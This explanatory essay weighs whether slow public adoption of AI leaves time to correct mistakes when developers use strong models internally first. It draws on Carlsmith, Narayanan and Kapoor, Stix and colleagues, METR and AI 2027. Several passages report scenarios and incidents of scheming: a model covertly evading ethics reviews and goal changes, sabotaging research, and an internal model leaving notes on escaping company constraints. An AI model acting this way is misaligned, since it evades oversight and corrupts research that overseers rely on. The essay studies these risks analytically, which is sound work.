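# Rapid AI progress inside developers before release, and the time left to correct mistakes

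## Internal use, release and adoption: what the terms mean

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, use them before selling them. Their engineers and researchers use the models to write software, analyze data and help run experiments. Customers may not get access to a model until weeks or months later, and some models never reach customers.

People who study AI risk disagree about how much time there will be to correct mistakes. New technology usually spreads slowly through an economy, and some of them find this reassuring because it leaves time to notice mistakes and fix them. Others reply that the companies that made the strongest systems already use them internally to help build the next generation. Part of the disagreement arises because both sides use words such as "deployment" loosely.

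Internal use, or internal deployment, means a company's use of a model it built for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organization Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Under that definition, internal deployment ends when an outsider gets access. The broader definition fits better because the developer's staff usually keep using the model after that.

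Release means making a model available outside the developer, either to selected partners (limited release) or to the public (general release). Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, is the spread of a released technology into the daily work of firms, governments and people. Adoption can take years, even when the release itself takes only a few hours.

### One model, from training to adoption

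Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, passed through most of these stages within a few months. The main record is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a type of document that developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities and safety.

Anthropic trained the model on public web text, private datasets and text generated by other models, then adjusted its behavior in a further round called post-training. Along the way, staff saved snapshots of it and worked with a "helpful only" version that had no safeguards, which lets testers find out what the model can do without them. A developer can train a model without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. During training, only the developer's staff can observe the model, and only its managers can stop the run.

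Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies. They tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested it for harmful manipulation and for signs that people could lose control of it. Developers choose which version outside testers see. The testers' results went into Anthropic's risk assessment, but one of the company's own officers had the final say on that assessment.

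Internal use began on February 24. Staff came to use the model widely, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction than we gave prior models", in a passage that a forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reproduces. (Affordances are the tools and permissions that a system has.) The most worrying behavior surfaced only then, after the review had cleared the model, as Anthropic acknowledged in a risk update that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses. The people who can observe a model at this stage are the staff who work with it and the staff who monitor its activity. Outsiders depend on the company's cooperation. METR, an independent organization that measures what AI systems can do, later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, and its report of November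 5 covers several models that the company had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic decided to start internal use and had the power to stop it. Its chief executive has since outlined a possible law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under his plan, regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

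Limited release began with the announcement on April 7. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it only to partner organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The partners could now observe the model directly, and everyone else could read about it. At this stage a developer can still end all use of the model, because it controls the servers the model runs on and can cut off partners' access.

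Anthropic decided against general release for Mythos Preview, though its own safety policy did not require this. When a developer releases a model to the public, researchers, journalists, competitors and criminals can probe it. The developer can withdraw the model, and a government can order a change. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and then cannot withdraw the model because copies are on other people's computers.

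In adoption, firms build the model into their accounting, customer service or software. Each firm can observe only its own use, and nobody sees all of it. A firm can stop using the model, and regulators can forbid particular uses, but stopping becomes more disruptive as more work depends on the model. Far more people can observe a model in wide use than one in training, but the model in wide use is much harder to stop.

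The release lag is the calendar time between a model's first internal use and its general release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues note. The information lag is the time between first internal use and when outsiders learn what the model can do. For Mythos Preview, the information lag was at most 42 days, from February 24 to April 7. Its release lag had no end because Anthropic withheld the model from the public.

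### Correction, and who has to know

The idea of correction comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report uses the word for cases in which an AI system starts to seek power that nobody meant it to have, and people notice and stop it. This can be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The idea also applies to any other mistake in a model. The correction window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point after which people can no longer fix it.

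People can correct a mistake in four ways.

| Kind of correction | What people do | Who acts | Must outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Retrain the model or patch it | The developer's engineers | No |
| Managerial | Pause training, restrict use or withdraw the model | The developer's managers | No |
| Legal | Order a change, ban a use or impose a fine | Regulators, courts and legislatures | Yes, the authority concerned |
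| Social | Refuse to buy, protest, change professional standards or found new institutions | Customers, the press, professions and voters | Yes, the wider public |

A technical fix can be quick, but it can also hide a fault. Carlsmith points out that if engineers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The engineers would then believe they had fixed the problem.

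Managers can act quickly too, though they risk falling behind competitors. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model until January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a correction, but it shows that managers can postpone training and reassign staff. According to Mathur, Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

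Legal and social correction start later, because regulators and the public first have to find out, but they can reach further. Carlsmith cites nuclear power as one case in which societies have held back a technology. Countries such as the United States cut back their use of it after high-profile accidents, though he adds that the cuts may well have done more harm than good. He uses climate change to show how long social correction can take. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, and the problem is still growing.

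The kinds of correction also depend on each other. A company has a strong reason to fix its product when failure is public. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, by Carlsmith's account, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Stix and colleagues argue that this pressure is weaker for internal use, where there are no customers to lose. So when outsiders don't know about a problem, regulators act later and managers have less reason to fix it.

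The information lag shortens the correction window for people outside the developer. Suppose that a developer's staff see a worrying sign on day 10 of internal use, that outsiders learn of the model on day 42, and that nobody can undo the damage after day 100. The developer then has 90 days to act, while regulators and the public have 58. If the damage becomes irreversible after day 40 instead, the developer has 30 days and outsiders learn of the model too late to act.

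Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk depends on people failing to correct mistakes in time. It has six steps. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Second, there will be strong incentives to build and use them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the systems that seek power will go wrong on a large scale, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning it will destroy humanity's long-term potential. Correction has to fail between the fourth and fifth steps, after the damage but before the loss of control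 becomes permanent. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and he called the estimate highly unstable.

His argument does not depend on sudden progress. He thinks people could watch failures grow worse over many years and still not solve the underlying problem. But rapid progress makes correction harder because it leaves less time to learn from failures and act on the lessons. He says one way it could come about is that AI systems might do more and more of the work of AI development.

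### Capabilities and impact

That process is called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Writers define it differently. Carlsmith means a particular system that repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". It is more useful to treat recursive self-improvement as a range, from partial help to a loop with no human in it. Anthropic's history covers much of that range. Its staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. By mid-2026 the agents ran code and passed hours of work to other agents. Each of these steps took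 place in internal use and required no customers.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in January 2023 of how fast this kind of feedback could make AI progress. Researchers call the transition from fairly capable to extremely capable AI a takeoff. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities, which is a rise in what AI systems can do, from a takeoff in impact, which is a rise in what they actually change in the economy or another domain.

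Davidson measures the takeoff in capabilities by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. "Could" here means that a system is capable enough in principle, whether or not any firm has adapted it to the job, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. Davidson gave roughly even odds that this takeoff would last less than three years, and a one-in-four chance that it would last less than one. He guessed that the takeoff in impact, from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to actual use in more than 95%, would take about ten years if the systems did what their makers intended.

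The impact lags for several reasons. Computers and the internet took decades to show up in economic growth because firms had to reorganize around them. Workers and organizations that stand to lose will resist. People will also hesitate to hand decisions to machines, even those with a good safety record. As long as humans must approve each step, they limit the speed of the whole process.

Davidson held this view only weakly and saw ways it could be wrong. A company may use its best model to speed up its own research instead of serving customers, hold back its products for a while, and then release much stronger ones all at once. If the systems do not share their makers' aims, their impact could jump when they stop respecting human decisions about where to use them. The distinction itself does not depend on Davidson's figures, which are uncertain because they date from early 2023 and rely on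 16 main parameters, many of them educated guesses.

Davidson expected an exception in AI research itself, where the lag would be short because regulation would matter less and the companies would be eager to use their own systems. He also expected AI to automate research before the wider economy. On this view, capabilities would take off inside the developers and speed up their research while offices, hospitals and ministries were still learning to use older models. Those institutions and their regulators would get most of the extra time that slow adoption provides. A slow takeoff in impact may therefore not help if the danger can arise during the takeoff in capabilities, while the model is still inside the company that built it.

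## The case that slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes

People who find slow adoption reassuring can accept Davidson's distinction between what AI systems can do and what they change. They think the dangers, like the benefits, come mainly with those changes. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions adapted. They present the essay as a worldview and a median forecast, give no probabilities, and exclude military AI.

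### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an idea to its effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide to use the products, and use spreads through society. A guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, splits this last part in two. Users have to learn the tool, and then organizations and laws have to change around it. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, and the limits come from the essay and the guide.

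| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance, and knowledge that organizations never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
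| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | The time organizations need to change workflows, and legislatures to change laws |

The product stage shows most clearly why they expect these limits to persist when methods improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more conditions and collect better data, which improved the cars further. That loop took more than two decades. A crash does far more harm than a lost game of chess, so the companies could expand each round of testing only a little.

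Caution slows the later stages too. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 cases in which institutions use software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and to help make decisions about them. Most of these institutions still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A case from medicine helps explain their reluctance to change. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis.

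The essay's main historical precedent is electrification, as studied by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Installing electric power did not make factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms in many industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

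David's study is good evidence about how long organizations take to change. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the factories were waiting for a benefit. Dynamo makers also could not use their dynamos to design better ones, which is what AI developers are trying to do with their models.

### Why they place the risk in use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence matters less than power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. For a very capable system to cause a catastrophe, they argue, it would have to acquire a great deal of power, and people would then have to lose control of it. Many AI safety researchers doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make a system's aims match those of its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the system from acquiring power. Organizations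 can give it only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install mechanisms that halt it when it crosses a set limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to trust AI systems gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an engineering problem that developers can address during development and use.

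Their examples of correction come mostly from products already in use. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Regulators revoked Cruise's license, and the company was due to shut down in 2025.

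Slow adoption can help because it exposes people in stages. If a fifth of hospitals buy a faulty tool, their patients suffer, but the remaining hospitals can wait for a repair or decline to buy. For this to work, the fault has to show up among the early users, somebody has to trace it to the product, and regulators or buyers have to act before everyone else adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this sequence failed with social media. Researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, and regulators were slow to act.

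### Weaker systems before stronger ones

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect a warning. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across the board, before anybody builds AGI itself. The weaker system would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. People would therefore have experience with something close to AGI before it arrived.

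Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual progress in 2008. Christiano made the claim checkable in a forum post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, by defining a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

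A four-year doubling is slow only compared with a faster takeoff. It means the economy grows about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano's essay argues that if weaker systems have large effects, the world starts to change quickly at an earlier date. Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated the essay at length.

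Christiano's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's both offer grounds for reassurance, but they conflict. Christiano expects weaker systems to provide a warning by having large effects soon after they are built, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects to take decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and developers keep improving their models every few months, much stronger systems will exist before the weaker ones have changed the economy enough to serve as a warning.

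Christiano's premise is also about what somebody will build, and a developer can build a model without releasing it. A company could use several slightly worse versions internally, and its staff would learn from all of them while everyone else learned only from the ones it released.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

AI adoption rose steadily through mid-2026, with measurable effects some way behind. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses US Census Bureau survey results showing that about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031, although adoption seldom follows a straight line. The survey figure counts firms rather than hours of use, so a company that uses AI for one small task counts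 as much as one that has reorganized around it.

Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what managers believe than of what AI has done.

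In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, in which a large gain in the first step shrinks as it moves toward users. But an AI developer that writes code for its own experiments doesn't need to publish the software or persuade anyone to download it, so some of the gain lost on the way to the public could survive inside the company, where other bottlenecks apply.

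Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same distinction between access and use with older figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. OpenAI later added "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to ChatGPT. Nearly a year after that, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day, according to the AI as Normal Technology guide.

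Critics reply that adoption of today's systems may be a poor guide to adoption of much better ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress accelerates sharply. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this would make AI normal. The surveys can't settle this dispute, since firms can report only on systems they have.

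### What they say about research automation

Surveys of firms in general also provide little information about the few companies that build the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this only briefly in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Because they think risk arises mainly from deployment, they wrote that the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. They allowed that recursive self-improvement might speed up progress in methods without limit, but thought it more likely that automation would increase gradually, because AI development already relies heavily on AI.

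Other observers also disagree about what the current use of AI in research means. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reports that some see the start of a feedback loop and others see ordinary tools. *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

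Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had so little to say about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he considers central to the disagreement. They replied in their guide that they do not think RSI will lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, and a better technical design cannot remove them. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

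In November 2025 they published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The signatories agree that AI will behave broadly as a normal technology until "strong AGI" is developed. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything those humans do faster and more cheaply. When AI automates one part of research, the remaining parts become the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically.

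Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI would come about. They do not think a company could develop it in the laboratory, for instance by training ever larger models. They think it would take repeated feedback from the real world, so even developers could progress only as fast as the world adopts AI. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

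The statement's claim that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI is already out of date. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, which left nobody able to verify the result, but they also described mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This evidence weakens one reason for expecting AI to remain mostly a tool until strong AGI arrives, although the tasks are limited and the agents are not strong AGI.

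All the signatories agree that rapid improvements in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret. They want companies to tell the public quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models. They also say current AI systems should not have autonomous control over data centers or technology companies.

This is a significant position for Narayanan and Kapoor to take, because rapid, secret progress at companies would matter much less if the risks began only with outside use. Their stated reason is that secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination. A long information lag would do that even if the harm came later and through outside use.

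### Harms that do not wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves do not apply the slow-adoption argument to deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their forecast for jobs but not their view of the risks, and in May 2026 they replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that the two rest on different arguments. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because adoption is slow. Their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI.

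The argument from slow adoption is strongest for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from faulty medical tools, unfair hiring systems or job losses. These problems can appear among early users while most people are still unaffected.

Slow adoption can leave institutions more vulnerable to attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those with weak defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They want these institutions to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. An institution that takes years to adopt new tools will also take years to defend itself with them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones, so restricting access would give defenders at most a few extra months. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience,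 the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm.

Harms that begin inside a developer may not require outside users. For example, staff might rely on a model with a hidden fault to build its successor. To cover such cases, a defender of the slow-adoption view must also assume that nothing irreversible can happen before release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework offers some support for that premise. A developer that sets a model to work on its own code is also deploying it, and can restrict its access, monitor it and stop it just as a bank or hospital could. But in their example of Cruise, a regulator outside the company provided the check. Inside an AI developer, the people who decide how much access a model gets also stand to gain from faster research. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" external to those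 systems, but "should be" is a recommendation that developers may not follow. *AI 2027* predicts that controls without alignment will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

Another possible defense is that laboratory research will slow down without outside feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AlphaZero and self-driving cars suggests that feedback is slower when tests involve real people and mistakes do serious harm than when a computer can run the tests and mistakes do little harm. Much AI research consists of experiments on computers, so it is closer to AlphaZero, although large training runs are expensive and take time.

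There might also be time to correct mistakes if outsiders learned of a problem soon enough to intervene. Slow adoption can't make that happen, because customers can't test a model until it is released.

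## The case that internal use removes that time

Critics of the slow-adoption view argue that a model can be dangerous before it is widely adopted. A developer can put its own model to work almost at once, without waiting for customers to adopt it. The work it values most is research on better models, and using the model for that research brings the next one sooner. Some serious harms can also begin inside the company, before anyone else has used the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made part of this argument in January 2025. That April, Stix and colleagues developed it at length, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors put dates on it in the scenario *AI 2027*.

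### The developer as its own first customer

An AI developer avoids most of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere. Its staff built the model, the model runs on computers the company already controls, and nobody has to negotiate a contract. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the work. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses each new model for its own research as soon as it is good enough.

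A developer still has to decide how far to trust its model. Stix and colleagues describe three levels of internal use. Staff can ask the model for help with everyday tasks, hand it part of their work and act on the results, or let it run whole projects as an independent worker. Human review is the main barrier between these levels. When Stix and colleagues wrote, good practice was for an engineer to check all AI-written code, but they thought AI systems might soon write code faster than people could check it. In *AI 2027*, one model does work in a day that takes people several days to verify.

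The company also has reasons to lower this barrier, since safeguards often make a model less useful and wider access lets it do harder work. Stix and colleagues admitted they had no public evidence of what internal models could access, so this part of their account was speculative. A year later, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) described internal models and the employees who use them as often having access to training infrastructure, safety tests, model weights and security controls. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which gives some idea of how quickly a developer can adopt its own model.

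Research is the most valuable internal use because AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has. Stix and colleagues suggest that if models could do this work, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions. The company could then gain more by using its best model than by selling access, and keeping the model private would deny it to competitors. They conclude that companies might increasingly hold back their strongest systems. Their clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and would therefore probably keep every earlier system to itself.

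The larger developers have continued to release models since then. Sales pay for the computing power that research needs, so a company has reasons to release a model as well as to withhold it. But the argument doesn't require the prediction that releases will stop, only a period in which the model does research inside the company and nobody outside can test it.

There are signs that developers put research first. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had increased the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. But that share may have been tiny to begin with, and the figure doesn't show how much faster the research went.

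*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes a developer's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. A model that does these tasks helps train its successor and helps decide whether that successor is safe.

### Harms that need no release

Manufacturers test the safety of most products, such as cars and toys, before sale because the main risk is to the people who buy them. METR argued that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a model or using it internally. It compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments subject to strict security long before anyone deploys them. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but objected to treating unreleased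 models as completely safe. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an accident with an internal model is like a new airplane falling on people who weren't passengers during a test flight.

Stix and colleagues worry most about a misaligned model that shapes its successors. They are especially concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically. In their example, developers tell a model to improve AI research. It first cuts the cost of training to a third, so they give it more resources and freedom. Then it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its goal. Each time it covertly gets around one, it succeeds at its task, and training reinforces the behavior. In the extreme case, it comes to seek power for its own sake, and by then it may have access to the systems that will replace it.

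Withdrawing a model caught sabotaging research might not solve the problem, because its successor might have learned from data or code it produced. METR pointed out that a model might also misbehave during training, which a test just before release cannot catch. A model could sabotage research in undramatic ways, such as fudging some numbers, hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers toward a dead end. Transformer considers it more likely that a model would do this by trying too hard to follow orders than out of hostility.

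There was little evidence for this harm in 2025, when Stix and colleagues could cite only incompetent scheming in controlled tests. Reuters has since reported, according to Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Leaving notes is far from corrupting a successor, but it is closer to that than the behavior in the earlier tests was.

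Theft does not require a misaligned model. A developer can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. For this reason METR considers training a model much less reversible than releasing it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release a model called Agent-2, and China steals it in February. The thieves copy about 4% of the weights from each of about 25 servers and finish in less than two hours.

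Secrecy offers some protection against theft, as METR conceded, and a developer can improve its security without waiting for outsiders to notice a problem. But if that security fails, people can do little to correct the mistake, since nobody can make a thief return every copy of the model.

Employees could also misuse an internal model, and METR doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Some employees work with helpful-only versions, which don't refuse harmful requests. Insider misuse was outside the main scope of Stix and colleagues' report, but they listed several forms of it. An employee might edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, so that the model always acts in the employee's interest, or tamper with training so that each new model is secretly loyal to that employee.

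A loosely similar case involved a public product, xAI's Grok 3. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed, its system prompt at one point told the model to ignore sources that say Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Outsiders could examine Grok 3 because xAI had released it. If someone added a similar instruction to an internal model, only colleagues could find it.

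A company could also gain power without stealing anything or breaking any rules. Outsiders often judge an AI company's progress by the data centers it builds and the chips it buys. Stix and colleagues argue that if models improved mainly through better software, a company could make enormous progress without buying more hardware, and there might be no "externally visible warning shots". A small group with exclusive access to such a model could use it for cyberattacks, political persuasion or even a coup, which would need far fewer human conspirators than past coups did. Kokotajlo argues in his AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that secrecy makes both loss of control and concentration of power more dangerous.

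Parts of this scenario depend on adoption. Stix and colleagues consider the threat of a coup greatest where armed forces have already integrated AI deeply into their operations, so a defense ministry that adopts AI slowly would be harder to take over in this way. They also mention the secret development of advanced weapons, which would not require anyone else to adopt AI. But someone would have to manufacture the weapons, and manufacturing is harder to hide than software development.

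### The gap between internal and public models in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* shows how these harms could build up while the public uses weaker models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe how much each of OpenBrain's models speeds up the company's work on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability.

| OpenBrain's model | Internal use begins | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with research without AI | What the public gets |
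|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times, later 2 times | The model itself, in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | No release by May 2027, and none planned soon |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | A smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | News that it exists, from a leak in October |

Competition strongly affects what OpenBrain releases. It releases Agent-1 after rivals' public models match its previous one, and Agent-3-mini after rivals release models that approach what it had in January. When OpenBrain is well ahead, it has less reason to release anything. If real companies behave this way, the capability gap will be widest when one developer has a large lead.

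According to a side note in *AI 2027*, about 200 OpenBrain staff know the full abilities of Agent-2, and only 10 of them work on alignment. About 50 US officials also know. The British government's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing. The public hears of Agent-4 while it is still unreleased, about a month after internal use begins, because a whistleblower leaks a memo to *The New York Times*.

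As research speeds up, more progress happens during the same lag between internal use and release. In the scenario, algorithmic progress in June 2027 runs at 10 times its normal rate, but overall progress runs at only about 5 times, because computing power grows no faster than before. At that overall rate, a four-month lag would contain about 20 months of progress at the normal pace.

The dates are weak evidence about what will happen. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the story as one of many possible futures and think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI system will be able to do all the coding work of a top engineer. The scenario is more useful for showing how a company could pull further ahead of what outsiders can see without deciding to deceive anyone.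 OpenBrain initially holds Agent-2 back because the model is dangerous and the company wants to concentrate on research.

### How much time outsiders would have

The release lag and the speed of research together determine whether outsiders can act in time. A simple formula shows how:

Spare time = D/s − L − R

D is the number of months, at today's pace of progress, from the first warning sign to the point where mistakes can no longer be corrected. Research automation speeds up progress by a factor of s, so progress that would take D months today takes D/s months. L is the release lag, and R is the time outsiders need to respond once they can examine the model. The formula assumes that the warning sign appears on the first day of internal use and that only the developer can see it until release. A positive result is the number of months left over, and a negative result means outsiders act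 too late.

*AI 2027* defines the speed-up the same way, so at s = 1.5 a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Its forecasts also have the form D/s. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate how long humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shorten the estimate to account for AI's help.

An example from Stix and colleagues corresponds to s = 2. They assume that algorithms improve threefold each year, so after a year a developer needs only a third as much computing power to train an equally good model. They then suppose that an internal model triples this rate to ninefold a year. That equals two threefold improvements in a row, so the company makes a year's normal progress every six months.

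Suppose, for illustration, that D = 12, L = 4 and R = 3. Nobody has measured D, real release lags have varied from weeks to months, and researchers disagree about s. The last column shows what happens if outsiders learn of the model one month after internal use begins instead of four.

| Speed-up (s) | Months until correction fails (D/s) | Spare time if outsiders learn at release | Spare time if outsiders learn after one month |
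|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | −1 month | 2 months |
| 3 | 4 | −3 months | 0 months |

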